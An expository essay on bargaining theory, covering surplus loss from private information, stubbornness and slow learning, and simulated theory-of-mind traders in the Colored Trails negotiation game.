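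But free bargaining is a strong assumption when the question is whether bargaining wastes surplus. Coase noticed that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay him more to reduce it. He treated such tactics as "preliminaries to an agreement" with no effect on the eventual use of the land, but they may still waste surplus while they last. If we count every obstacle to a deal, including bluffing and ignorance, as a transaction cost, the theorem becomes nearly true by definition and is of little use for predicting which negotiations will succeed.

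### Demands that don't fit together

In the Nash demand game, two agents state at the same time how much of a pie they want, and neither can make a second offer. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Rose and Bill each demand a share of a pie of 10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If Bill demands 7, Rose's best reply is 3, since asking for more would leave her with nothing, and Bill's best reply to 3 is 7. A 7–3 split is therefore an equilibrium, as is every other exact division, including 5–5 and 1–9, and all of them are efficient. But it is also an equilibrium for both to demand the entire pie and get nothing, because neither can gain by changing only its own demand. The agents can also ask for too little. If both demand 3, they leave 4 unclaimed.

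Here the agents know the values and may both be perfectly rational, but rationality alone doesn't tell them which division to expect. The tough-or-yield game had the same difficulty with only two strategies on each side. Binmore and colleagues describe a solution that Nash suggested in 1953. Suppose the agents are slightly unsure how large the pie is, so that a larger demand always adds a little to the risk of losing everything. An agent that demands 7 has more to lose than one that demands 3, so with an uneven split at least one of them would want to change its demand. If they care only about money and failure leaves both with nothing, the equilibrium is at equal demands. In general, as the uncertainty shrinks, the agreements approach Nash's bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. His argument covers only equilibria in which the agents have some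 chance of agreeing, so it helps them choose among divisions but doesn't guarantee a deal.

Equal shares do not prove that nothing was lost. In a model by Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each agent chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. The only equilibrium splits the pie evenly. To see what this might cost, suppose that the chance of breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels and that each agent's share is in proportion to its toughness. An agent with toughness a, facing a partner with toughness b, then expects

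(1 − a − b) × a/(a + b) = a/(a + b) − a.

When both agents choose their best level of toughness, each picks a quarter. The talks then break down half of the time, so the expected total is half the pie. Two agents with almost no toughness would split nearly the whole pie, but each would want to be a little tougher than the other. The successful negotiations end in an even split, so looking only at them would miss the loss.

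### Values that only one side knows

Rubinstein's proposer can make the smallest acceptable offer because it knows what its partner will accept. A proposer without that knowledge risks losing the trade by asking for more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, discuss a game by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson that shows how much surplus this risk can waste. An object is worth c to its seller and v to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and considers the other's equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They write down prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher than the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

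Honest prices would produce every worthwhile trade. But a buyer who raises his bid pays more whenever a trade would have gone through anyway, so he has a reason to bid less than v. Suppose that sellers ask for 2c/3 + 1/4, which spreads their prices evenly from 1/4 upwards. If a buyer raises his bid b by a tiny amount, he gains v − b on each extra trade that he wins, but he pays half of the increase on all the trades with sellers who ask for less than b. His best bid balances the two:

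v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation for a seller facing such buyers gives the price we started from, 2c/3 + 1/4, so the two rules form an equilibrium. The buyer's price is higher than the seller's only when v exceeds c by more than 1/4.

A buyer values an object at 0.6, and the seller's cost is 0.4. If he bids 0.483 and she asks for 0.517, they don't trade, and they lose a surplus of 0.2. Each gives up some chance of a deal for a better price, which is the right choice given what they know.

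Let g = v − c be the gain from a trade. For positive g, the probability density is 1 − g, so the average gain is the integral of g(1 − g) over the gaps at which trade happens. Honest traders would trade at every gap from 0 to 1 and gain 1/6 on average. The agents trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, so they gain 9/64, or about 84% of the full amount. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the surplus, because the trades they miss have the smallest gains.

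This game also has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Let each agent choose in advance, before learning its own value, between honest prices and the equilibrium formula, which for nearly every trade that matters means bidding low or asking high. The average gains follow by integration, with the buyer's first:

| | Seller is honest | Seller uses the formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 0.083, 0.083 (total 0.167) | 0.053, 0.106 (total 0.159) |
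| **Buyer uses the formula** | 0.106, 0.053 (total 0.159) | 0.070, 0.070 (total 0.141) |

Each agent earns more by using the formula than by being honest, whatever the other side does, but both would do better if both were honest. The earlier bargaining over the caps was a game of chicken because two bluffs always destroyed the deal. Here, two distorted prices destroy only the marginal deals, so enough surplus survives that an agent still gains by distorting when its partner does too.

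A better procedure might seem to be the answer. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can solve the problem completely under these conditions:

- One seller has a single indivisible object and one buyer wants it. Both are neutral towards risk.
- Each knows their own value and sees the other's as an independent random draw from a range in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so the object may be worth more to either of them.
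- Participation is voluntary, meaning that an agent of any value expects at least not to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

When all of these hold, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The proof covers every possible procedure, including haggling and sealed bids, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both agents for their values in private, work out what each would have done, and carry out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which would then not have been in equilibrium. So the proof only needs to show that no procedure in which agents report their values honestly is fully efficient.

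Getting both agents to report honestly and trade whenever v exceeds c requires an outside subsidy. A mediator could let the buyer pay the seller's reported cost and let the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Neither agent could then improve its own price by lying, but the mediator would have to add v − c to every sale. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the expected subsidy is 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough. Without a subsidy, no voluntary procedure can achieve more in that example than the 84% in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. Their game also has worse equilibria. In one, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for 1, so nobody trades, and no individual can gain by changing price.

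Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an example where their theorem's conditions don't hold. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. A fixed price also works if the buyer always values the object more than the seller does, because it can be set between the seller's range of values and the buyer's. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of papers showing that trade becomes nearly efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The theorem concerns a single object, and deals with several parts need their own analysis. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) provide one for two agents and two assets in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

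The theorem implies that some loss is unavoidable but doesn't give its size. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) limits the loss for one large class of cases. If the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information destroys at most half of the possible gains.

People in the laboratory behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had pairs of people bargain with and without knowledge of each other's payoffs. Private information made the results significantly less efficient, and McKelvey and Page rejected the Coase theorem for that condition in favour of a generalised version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. But they also observed a substantial number of breakdowns that the Coase theorem doesn't predict.

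### A reputation for stubbornness

An agent can know exactly what a deal is worth to its partner and still not know how the partner bargains. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds this uncertainty to Rubinstein's model. Each agent is probably rational but has a small chance of being stubborn, which means it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational agent can pretend to be stubborn by demanding that share. If it demands anything else, it reveals that it is rational, and when offers are frequent it soon has to concede. So each agent holds out, waiting for the other to concede first.

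Suppose that both demand a share a, which is more than half. Conceding now gives an agent 1 − a. Waiting a moment longer costs it a little of that, at its rate of impatience r, but if the other agent concedes in that moment it gains the difference between a and 1 − a, which is 2a − 1. For both to be willing to wait, the partner's rate of conceding has to balance the cost against the gain:

rate of conceding = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1).

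Suppose a is 0.6 and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. Each agent then concedes at a rate of 2% a day. The longer neither concedes, the more convinced each becomes that the other is stubborn. If each agent had a 5% chance of being stubborn at the start, this can go on for up to 150 days, after which only stubborn agents are left.

A rational agent in this contest gets no more than 0.4 on average, the amount it would get by conceding on the first day, because it is indifferent between conceding then and later. Two rational agents could have split the pie evenly and had 0.5 each, so together they lose at least 2a − 1, or 20% of the pie. A demand of 0.7 would raise the loss to 40%. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, since the agents fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which happens one time in 400.

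Making stubborn agents rarer doesn't reduce the waste in this symmetric example, because rational agents keep pretending to be stubborn for longer. But Abreu and Gul found that if agents can choose among many demands, including moderate ones, the delay disappears as stubbornness becomes very rare. So a small doubt about whether the other side is stubborn can waste much of the surplus, but how much depends on which stubborn types the agents think might exist.

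An agent has the advantage if it is more patient than its partner or more likely to be stubborn. Its partner then has to concede at the start with some probability, which shortens the wait. Convincing your partner that you won't concede is therefore valuable, as in chicken, and the waste comes from both agents trying to do it.

### Agents that are still learning

All of these results describe agents in equilibrium, whose expectations about each other are already correct. An agent that is still learning lacks such expectations and may behave quite differently. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, each agent's beliefs about its partner don't change with experience. Binmore and colleagues point out that this can be odd. If an agent was supposed to offer an even split but has demanded 60% in every round so far, its partner must still expect an even split next time. A learning partner would start to expect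 a demand of 60%.

The evidence from people is also unsettled. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, judged that important bargaining experiments raised questions about the theory that were still unresolved.

In the ultimatum game, learning agents can reach a different division than agents with foresight would. The game is Rubinstein's with only one offer. One agent proposes a division of 10 dollars, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept 1 dollar, so a proposer with foresight offers 1 dollar and keeps 9. Suppose instead that both agents learn by trial and error, and that the responder starts by refusing half of all low offers. The proposer earns 4.5 dollars on average from offering 1 dollar and 5 from offering an even split, so it learns to offer an even split. The responder loses only 1 dollar each time it refuses, so it is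 slow to learn to accept low offers, and it has no more chances to learn once those offers stop. The pair can therefore settle on an even split, but each refusal before then destroys the full 10 dollars.

In the demand game, learning agents may never settle on a pair of demands. Suppose two agents share a pie of 10, and each chooses the best reply to the other's last demand. If both start by demanding 7, both get nothing and switch to 3. Each then sees that the other demanded only 3, so both go back to 7. They alternate forever and get an average total of 3 out of 10, although each agent's demand would have been right if its partner had repeated its last one. A longer memory doesn't help two identical agents. If each chooses the demand that would have earned the most against its partner's whole record of 7s and 3s, it demands 7 when the partner has demanded 3 more than three sevenths of the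 time, and 3 when the partner has done so less often. The agents still switch at the same time, both end up demanding 3 about three sevenths of the time, and the average total falls to about 2.6. Differences in what the agents have seen, or a little randomness, can break this pattern and let them settle on 7 and 3.

In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022), two agents repeatedly divided a sum of money without communicating. After each round, each agent saw what the other had demanded and updated its estimate of how the other would react to its own demands, which let it plan several rounds ahead. The agents learned to coordinate, reaching compatible demands more often and earning more individually. But they were not purely greedy, because their reward measured both their own profit and how fully the pair exploited the potential of the game. The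 experiment shows that learners can coordinate in this game when their reward encourages it. It leaves open whether agents that learn only from their own profit would do the same.

A selfish agent can also end the cycle between 7 and 3 if it stops learning and demands 7 every time. Its partner then switches to 3 and stays there. The pair wastes nothing, and the agent that stopped learning gets more than twice as much as its partner.

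## Simulated traders who adapt slowly to gain a larger share

In the demand game, an agent that stopped learning got the larger share because its partner kept adapting. De Weerd and colleagues found a similar advantage for traders who adapt slowly in a more complex game, where software traders bargain over several goods without knowing each other's needs. They also simulated games in which both traders adapt slowly.

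### Colored Trails

The game, Colored Trails, is a test-bed for studying how people and programs make decisions in groups. Two players start on the central square of a five-by-five board, whose other squares have random colours. Each player has four randomly coloured chips, and must give up a chip of a neighbouring square's colour to step onto that square. Each player's goal is one of the 12 squares at least three steps from the centre, and neither knows the other's goal.

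A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, the players can trade. One proposes a new division of all eight chips, and the other accepts, makes a counter-offer or withdraws. If either withdraws, both keep the chips they started with. There is no deadline, and a player may repeat an offer that the other has refused, but each player loses 1 point per round.

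In an example by de Weerd and colleagues, one player, here called Rose, has three grey chips and a black one. The other, here called Bill, has three white chips and a grey one. Rose can take two of the three steps to her goal, which leaves her with two spare chips and a score of 300. She needs one white chip to reach the goal. If she gives Bill two grey chips for a white one, her score rises by 500 to 800. If Bill needs none of these chips for his own route, he gains 50 from having one more chip, so the total surplus is 550.

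Rose could also ask for two white chips in return for one grey. Her gain would rise to 600 and Bill would lose 50, so the total would still be 550. Competing over spare chips only moves points between the players. The surplus comes from getting a chip to someone who needs it to finish a route, and the players lose that surplus if they argue over spare chips until one of them walks away.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information* (2013), gave players 500 points for reaching the goal and deducted 100 for each step they fell short, with no points for the steps they took. For any given goal, its scoring rule and the one used here differ only by a constant, so a trade changes a player's score by the same amount under both. The scores here follow the later journal version.

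### How a zero-order trader decides

A zero-order trader has no concept of its partner's goal. It estimates how likely the partner is to accept each possible offer, and calculates

expected score = (chance of acceptance × score if accepted) + (chance of refusal × score with no deal).

The trader then finds the offer with the highest expected score. It makes that offer, accepts the partner's latest offer, or withdraws without a deal, depending on which looks best.

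The trader learns in two ways how likely its partner is to accept an offer. Between games, it groups past offers by how many chips each side would give, ignoring colour, and records how often the partner accepted each kind. If the partner accepted 220 of 250 offers of two chips for one, the trader starts the next game with an estimate of 88% for every such offer. Within a game, it lowers its estimates after each refusal or counter-offer, by an amount that depends on its learning speed λ, a fixed number between 0 and 1.

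When the partner refuses an offer, the trader multiplies its estimate for each possible offer by (1 − λ)ⁿ, where n is the number of colours in which that offer would give the trader at least as many chips as the refused one. When the partner makes a counter-offer, the trader makes a similar reduction, but n is the number of colours in which the possible offer would give the partner fewer chips than it just asked for.

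Suppose Rose is a zero-order trader choosing between the two offers above. From past games, she estimates an 80% chance that Bill will accept the demanding offer (one grey for two white) and a 90% chance that he will accept the modest one (two grey for one white). Her expected gains are 480 and 450, so she makes the demanding offer, and Bill refuses. The demanding offer matches itself in all five colours, so its n is 5. For the modest offer n is 3, because it would leave her with fewer grey and fewer white chips than the demanding offer. With a learning speed of 0.2, her estimates fall to 26% and 46%, and her expected gains to 157 and 230, so she switches to the modest offer.

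A slower Rose would hold out for longer. Leaving Bill's counter-offers aside, this is how many refusals it takes before she asks for less:

| Rose's learning speed | Refusals before she makes the modest offer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0 | She never does |

At a learning speed of 1, a single refusal reduces both estimates to zero, so she does not make the modest offer either. She accepts any proposal from Bill that beats no deal, and otherwise withdraws. Very fast learning can waste surplus too, because the trader gives up on deals its partner would have taken.

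### Two zero-order traders

De Weerd and colleagues paired traders with different learning speeds and measured how much negotiation changed each one's score. For each pairing, they averaged over 10 runs of 1,000 games, each on a new board, after 200 uncounted practice games. They left out games in which either player could reach its goal without trading. After 100 rounds without agreement, a game ended and each trader lost 100 points. The traders did not know about the round limit.

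The average scores had a standard error of at most 9.12 points, which measures how much they would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the simulations. The researchers treated a difference of 24 points or more as significant at the 1% level. That threshold seems lenient because both averages in a comparison vary. If each has a standard error of 9.12, the difference has to be about 33 points. The higher threshold hardly matters when trade breaks down completely, but it could matter for a small difference in scores between two similar speeds.

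Zero-order traders did well when both had a learning speed of about 0.2. They gained a combined total of more than 400 points per game and needed 4.4 rounds on average, although neither modeled the other as having a goal.

Each trader could raise its own score by learning more slowly than its partner, even though slower traders tended to negotiate for longer. The only exception was against a partner with a learning speed of 0. Two traders at that speed were the only zero-order pair that gained nothing on average, even though they still learned between games, since the learning speed affects only what happens within a game.

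### A prisoner's dilemma with an exception

We can test de Weerd and colleagues' comparison with the prisoner's dilemma by treating a trader with a speed of 0.2 as a cooperator and one with a speed of 0 as greedy. Their description of the results is enough to rank the four payoffs.

The payoffs rank T > R > S > P, which makes this a game of chicken. A trader facing a partner at 0.2 gains by slowing down to 0, so T is greater than R. The pair's total is highest when both are at about 0.2, so if one slows down and gains, the other must lose at least as much. R is therefore greater than S. Two traders at 0 gain nothing or lose points, so P is at most zero. Every other zero-order pair gains, so S is positive and greater than P.

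The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma works better for two positive speeds, such as 0.2 and 0.1. A trader does better with the slower speed whichever speed its partner chooses, but the pair's total is lower when both choose it. So zero-order traders have a reason to keep slowing down until one reaches 0, and then the other has a reason to stop slowing down.

The journal article claims that natural selection among zero-order traders eventually makes all negotiation fail, but the researchers did not simulate selection. They kept both traders' learning speeds fixed in each simulation and inferred an "evolutionary pressure" from how average scores changed with speed. The 2013 version says only that this pressure may lead to failure.

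If everyone else had a speed of 0, a trader who adapted would earn more than they did, because it would at least make some deals. Its descendants would spread, so a population in which nobody ever adapts is not stable. Some invented numbers that fit the ranking above illustrate this. Let T, R, S and P be 250, 200, 120 and −100, and let traders meet at random. When a fraction x of them have a speed of 0, those traders earn

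250(1 − x) − 100x = 250 − 350x

on average, and the others earn 200 − 80x. The two are equal when x is about 0.19. Selection would stop there, with an average total of 370 points per pair instead of 400. Only about 3% of the pairs would consist of two traders who never adapt.

The loss could be much larger if traders can adapt slowly rather than not at all. Selection might then favour adaptation speeds close to 0, at which every deal takes a long time but most still go through. How much surplus would remain depends on how speeds change from one generation to the next and on who trades with whom. The simulations did not cover any of this.

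### Why slowness works as commitment

A much simpler model than Colored Trails shows when a trader gains by adapting slowly. Two agents have a pie of 10, and each starts by demanding 7. In every round, the first lowers its demand by a and the second by b, and the round costs each of them c. They have to close a gap of 4 between their demands and the size of the pie, which takes 4 ÷ (a + b) rounds. The first agent therefore ends up with

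7 − 4(a + c) ÷ (a + b).

If b is greater than c, this increases as a gets smaller. In other words, an agent gains by slowing down as long as its partner concedes more in each round than the round costs. With c = 0.1, the payoffs at three speeds are as follows, with the row agent first:

| | Partner concedes 0.5 | Partner concedes 0.2 | Partner never concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent concedes 0.5** | 4.6, 4.6 | 3.6, 5.3 | 2.2, 6.2 |
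| **Agent concedes 0.2** | 5.3, 3.6 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent never concedes** | 6.2, 2.2 | 5, 1 | No deal |

This is a prisoner's dilemma when traders have only the first two speeds, and a game of chicken when they have only the fastest and the slowest. It is chicken because a trader whose partner never concedes gets 2.2 by conceding at 0.5, but gets nothing and loses 0.1 a round by matching that partner. Zero-order traders in Colored Trails show the same pattern.

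If both agents keep slowing down together, they have no reason to slow further once each concedes exactly c per round. At that point each gets 3, and they have lost 4 of the original 10. This loss does not depend on c, because with a smaller penalty per round the agents would haggle for longer. In Colored Trails, each round takes 1 point from a trader and a spare chip is worth 50, so waiting many rounds for one more chip can still be worthwhile. De Weerd and colleagues chose this low penalty deliberately, and it helps make slowness attractive. A much higher penalty would make very slow concessions unprofitable, though judging from the model, it would not prevent waste by itself.

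Adapting slowly works as a commitment because the partner adapts instead. In Abreu and Gul's model, an agent profits from a reputation for stubbornness only if its partner thinks it might really be stubborn. A zero-order partner concedes without this belief. The partner lowers its estimates and asks for less when the other trader keeps refusing, without knowing the reason for the refusals or that learning speeds exist.

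For this to work, a slow trader must also be unable to change its speed partway through. De Weerd and colleagues ensured this by making speed a fixed property of each trader. If two traders at speed 0 could notice that they were stuck, either would do better by starting to adapt.

### A first-order trader prevents some breakdowns

A first-order trader tries to work out where its partner is going and how it will respond. It does this in four steps:

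1. When the partner makes an offer, the trader rules out every goal for which that offer would not raise the partner's score. Among the remaining goals, it favours those for which the offer comes close to the best one it could have made itself in the partner's place.
2. For each possible goal, it predicts how a zero-order partner would respond to each offer it might make. If it expects the partner to accept, it values the offer at the score it would then have. If it expects a withdrawal, it uses the score with no deal, and if it expects a counter-offer, it uses whichever is better, the counter-offer or no deal.
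3. It averages these values over the possible goals, and mixes the result with its own zero-order estimate. The more closely the partner's offers fit the first-order prediction, the more weight the prediction gets.
4. It makes its best offer, accepts the partner's or withdraws, by the same comparison as a zero-order trader.

Suppose Bill offers his grey chip for Rose's black one. A zero-order Rose would conclude only that he is less likely to accept an offer that doesn't give him the black chip. A first-order Rose asks which goals the black chip would help him reach. The swap would raise his score by 600 if his goal were in the bottom right corner, but by only 50 if it were in the bottom left. If it were in the bottom left, he could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead, so she thinks that location is unlikely.

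A first-order trader can also make an offer that it expects its partner to refuse, if it thinks the refusal will lead to a useful counter-offer. But it doesn't know its partner's learning speed, so it assumes the partner learns as fast as it does. Its own learning speed therefore also determines how flexible it thinks its partner is. A trader with a speed of 0 expects its partner never to budge, while one with a speed of 1 expects its partner to leave quickly if the offers are too demanding.

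With repeated offers, first-order traders neither earned more than zero-order ones nor increased the total surplus. The researchers had expected both, having already found that first-order reasoning helped a great deal in single-offer versions of the game. When a zero-order trader made the first offer and a first-order trader responded, both gained at every combination of speeds. But the zero-order trader did best at a speed of 0, where it took most of the surplus. The best total was no higher than for two zero-order traders.

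The first-order trader gets the smaller share, even though it understands the situation better, because it looks for a deal its partner will accept. Once it finds one, the partner has no reason to concede anything. Yielding is still the first-order trader's best reply, as it is against a stubborn opponent in the game of chicken, because a small share is better than no deal.

A first-order trader does not always prevent breakdown, however. When it made the first offer and its learning speed was 0.4 or lower, it withdrew before offering anything, and both traders scored zero. At the start of a game it does not know its partner's goal, and a slow first-order trader assumes that its partner is also slow to change its mind, so it concludes that looking for a deal is not worthwhile. Withdrawing avoids the penalty for a long negotiation but loses the whole surplus, as happens when two zero-order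 traders never give way. A first-order trader that makes the first offer is therefore better off learning quickly, while its zero-order partner still does best with a learning speed of 0.

### Two first-order traders

When both traders used first-order reasoning, the total was highest if both learned as fast as possible. The slower trader generally got the larger share, as with zero-order traders, but for a different reason. A fast first-order trader assumes that its partner learns just as fast and will soon decide that the talks are hopeless, so it makes generous offers to keep the partner from leaving. The slower trader benefits from these offers even if it was not going to leave.

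First-order traders benefit from adapting more slowly only down to a speed of about 0.2, below which they do badly. De Weerd and colleagues therefore expect selection to bring these traders close to 0.2. At that speed they still reach agreements, but together they gain less than two fast traders would.

The first-order case fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the zero-order case does. In the tough-or-yield game, being tough was the best reply to a tough partner only if enough of the pie was left when both were tough. Two first-order traders with a learning speed of 0.2 still have a deal worth making, whereas two zero-order traders with a learning speed of 0 do not. The fit is not certain, since it also requires a fast trader to gain by slowing down when its partner is already slow. The researchers' account implies this but does not give the scores at those two speeds.

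### The Red King effect

Biologists had found a related advantage of slowness before these simulations. Species that compete directly, such as a parasite and its host, usually benefit from evolving quickly, because each has to keep up with the other's defences or attacks. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied two species that help each other and found that the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

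For example, an ant may protect a caterpillar in return for food, and each species can be generous or selfish. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the model with these payoffs. If only one side is selfish, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both are selfish, each gets 0, and if both are generous, each gets k. When k is between 1 and 2, the game is chicken.

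Let k be 1.5 and let y be the fraction of the other species that is selfish. A selfish individual then gets 2(1 − y) on average, and a generous one gets 1.5(1 − y) + y. Generosity is better if y is more than a third. Suppose half of each species is selfish at the start. Generosity is then better in both species, so it spreads in both, but faster in the one that evolves faster. Once less than a third of the faster species is selfish, selfishness becomes better in the slower one. The faster species ends up entirely generous and the slower one entirely selfish.

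In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) explain that slow evolution "ties the hands of a species" and so lets it commit to threats. "Threat" is a metaphor here. The caterpillars adapt to what the ants currently do, and they have more time to adapt when the ants change slowly.

Bergstrom and Lachmann treated the speed of evolution as given and asked who benefits from it, while de Weerd and colleagues, in their work on Colored Trails, argued that speed itself would evolve. When one species is slow and the other fast, both end up in a stable arrangement that wastes nothing. The waste in Colored Trails comes from both traders trying to be the slow one.

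### When slowness does not pay

The Red King effect depends on whether the two species start out mostly selfish or mostly generous. According to the Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003), the slower species benefits if most encounters are between two selfish individuals, because the faster one is then first to become generous. The faster species gets the larger share if most encounters are between two generous individuals, because it is then first to become selfish. Bergstrom and Lachmann expected a mostly selfish start because a species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most of its members should come from such places.

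Whether slow adaptation helps also depends on the payoffs. If k is 0.5 in the ant and caterpillar example, selfishness is better until more than 60% of the other species is selfish. If half of each species is selfish at the start, selfishness spreads in both. The faster species passes 60% first, so the slower one becomes generous and gets the smaller share.

Even when k is above 1, the slower side's advantage may not last. Veller and colleagues added chance and rare mutations, which occasionally move a pair of finite populations from one stable arrangement to the other. The slower side still benefited in the short run, but the long-run advantage went to the side under stronger natural selection, which evolves faster. A difference in generation time had no long-run effect. The short-run results come from calculations with particular parameter values, while the long-run results are exact if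 mutations are rare enough.

Other changes to the model can also remove or reverse the effect. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, the effect need not persist when more than two individuals interact at once. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can move the advantage from the slower side to the faster one or back.

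Learning slowly is a disadvantage when there is no joint surplus to protect. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that choose how quickly their pricing software learns, and mentions ongoing work in which players in zero-sum games always have an incentive to learn faster. Competing firms can profit from learning slowly, but for almost the opposite reason to traders in Colored Trails. A slow zero-order trader profits because its partner adapts, while a firm in the pricing model may learn slowly to keep its rival from adapting faster or to prolong a period of high prices.

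Slow learners can also preserve cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations of agents that learn how to respond to each other's previous moves in a repeated game. For each arrangement of learning speeds, it reports 500 simulations in which populations that had learned to cooperate were disturbed. None of the agents returned to reliably answering cooperation with cooperation when they all learned at the same speed, but all of them did when speeds varied. They recovered because the slower learners had kept more of their willingness to cooperate while the others were losing theirs.

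## What second-order reasoning changes

A first-order trader tries to work out what its partner wants, but assumes that the partner looks only at behaviour and doesn't do the same. A second-order trader expects its partner to reason about its goal, so it chooses offers partly for what they will reveal about that goal. When de Weerd and colleagues gave their simulated traders this ability, the learning speed that was best for a trader also became best for the pair, as long as the partner could reason about goals too.

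### The black chip

On the board from the earlier example, Rose has three grey chips and a black one, Bill has three white chips and a grey one, and Bill has just offered his grey chip for her black one. Rose can reach her goal with two white chips and a grey one, or with one chip of each colour. She needs at least one of Bill's white chips either way, but she needs her black chip only for the second route. Bill doesn't know which chips Rose needs to reach her goal.

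First-order reasoning lets Rose narrow Bill's goal down to three likely squares. Bill can reach two of them with one chip of each colour, which leaves Rose the route with two white chips. He can reach the third with two white chips and two grey ones, and Rose can then take the route that uses the black chip. For each square, some trade gets both players to their goals, but as de Weerd and colleagues note in the 2013 version of their work, no single offer is certain to do so. A first-order Rose therefore has to choose an offer without knowing whether it will work.

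A second-order Rose can let Bill help her search for a deal. She offers the black chip and a grey chip for two of his white ones. Even if he refuses, he can infer that she has little use for the black chip. Since he also knows his own goal, he is well placed to find a trade that suits them both.

She can also exploit what Bill infers from her offers. His offer suggested that he wants the black chip. If Rose replies with an offer in which she keeps it, he may conclude that she needs it too and that he will have to give up more to get it. Suppose his goal is one of the two squares that he can reach with one chip of each colour. After the honest trade, each of them would have 850 points, 800 for reaching a goal three steps away and 50 for a spare chip. If Bill instead gives up two white chips for the black chip alone, Rose has 900 points and he has 800. The trick moves 50 points from Bill to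 Rose and leaves the total at 1,700. But Bill may decide that she will never part with the black chip and withdraw, leaving Rose with the 300 points she started with.

Rose may even make an offer that she wants Bill to refuse, because she expects to like his counteroffer. First-order traders also do this, but a second-order trader expects the counteroffer to reflect what the partner has just learned about the trader's goal. Some offers reveal much more than others. Of two offers that de Weerd and colleagues compare on this board, one rules out five of the 12 squares that could be Rose's goal and the other rules out only two.

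### How a second-order trader compares offers

A second-order trader takes each goal that its partner might have and predicts how a first-order partner with that goal would respond to an offer. It values these responses and averages over the possible goals as a first-order trader does, and then calculates

value of an offer = c × second-order estimate + (1 − c) × first-order estimate,

where c is its confidence, between 0 and 1, in the second-order prediction. The first-order estimate is itself a mixture of this kind, with the zero-order estimate as the other ingredient. If the trader's confidence is 0.6 in the second-order prediction and 0.5 in the first-order one, the three estimates have weights of 60%, 20% and 20%.

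Traders begin every game by reasoning as deeply as they can. In the simulations, they typically lost confidence early on because they did not yet know their partner's goal and predicted its behaviour badly. They regained confidence as more offers came in.

Under this rule, Rose informs or misleads Bill, depending on which she expects to earn her more points.

### The speed that suits both

A second-order trader usually earned more than a first-order partner, whichever of them made the first offer and however fast either learned. The second-order trader's learning speed had little effect on the pair's total earnings. The first-order trader's speed had a much larger effect, and the 2013 version adds that the same speed maximized both that trader's earnings and the total. But when both traders were first-order, each could gain by slowing down, even though the total was highest when both learned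 quickly.

Two second-order traders split the surplus roughly evenly. Their scores varied little with learning speed, but each trader scored slightly higher at a speed just above zero, where their total score was also highest. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that these traders do not face the social dilemma that lower-order traders do. They attribute this to "calculated selfishness", since the traders still care only about their own scores.

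Against a zero-order partner, second-order traders did no better than first-order ones, and the two sets of results were indistinguishable by eye. The zero-order trader could still take most of the surplus by not adapting. It makes no inferences about its partner's goal, so a second-order trader gains nothing by trying to shape them.

Two second-order traders also never matched the best total for two zero-order traders, which was over 400 points. The researchers attribute this partly to longer negotiations, because second-order traders often open with offers they expect their partner to refuse. But the extra rounds can't account for much. Negotiations in the simulations lasted at most 15 rounds on average, with one exception, apparently the zero-order pair that never adapts. Each trader loses a point per round, so a pair loses at most 30 points on average, compared with about 9 for the best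 zero-order pair. Any shortfall beyond about 20 points must come from worse or missed trades.

Second-order reasoning makes a good outcome more stable but doesn't improve the best outcome. Zero-order traders can do very well together, but each has an incentive to act in a way that undermines that result.

### Why slowing down stops paying

De Weerd and colleagues' formulas suggest a cause, though they did not run a separate simulation to isolate it. A first-order trader assumes that its partner learns as fast as it does, so its own learning speed determines how generous it thinks it has to be. A second-order trader imagines a partner who also searches offers for clues about goals. Learning speed isn't a direct factor in the formula for updating beliefs about goals, so even a slow second-order trader expects one well-chosen offer to teach its partner a lot. It can use such an offer to look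 for a better trade instead of waiting for its partner to give in.

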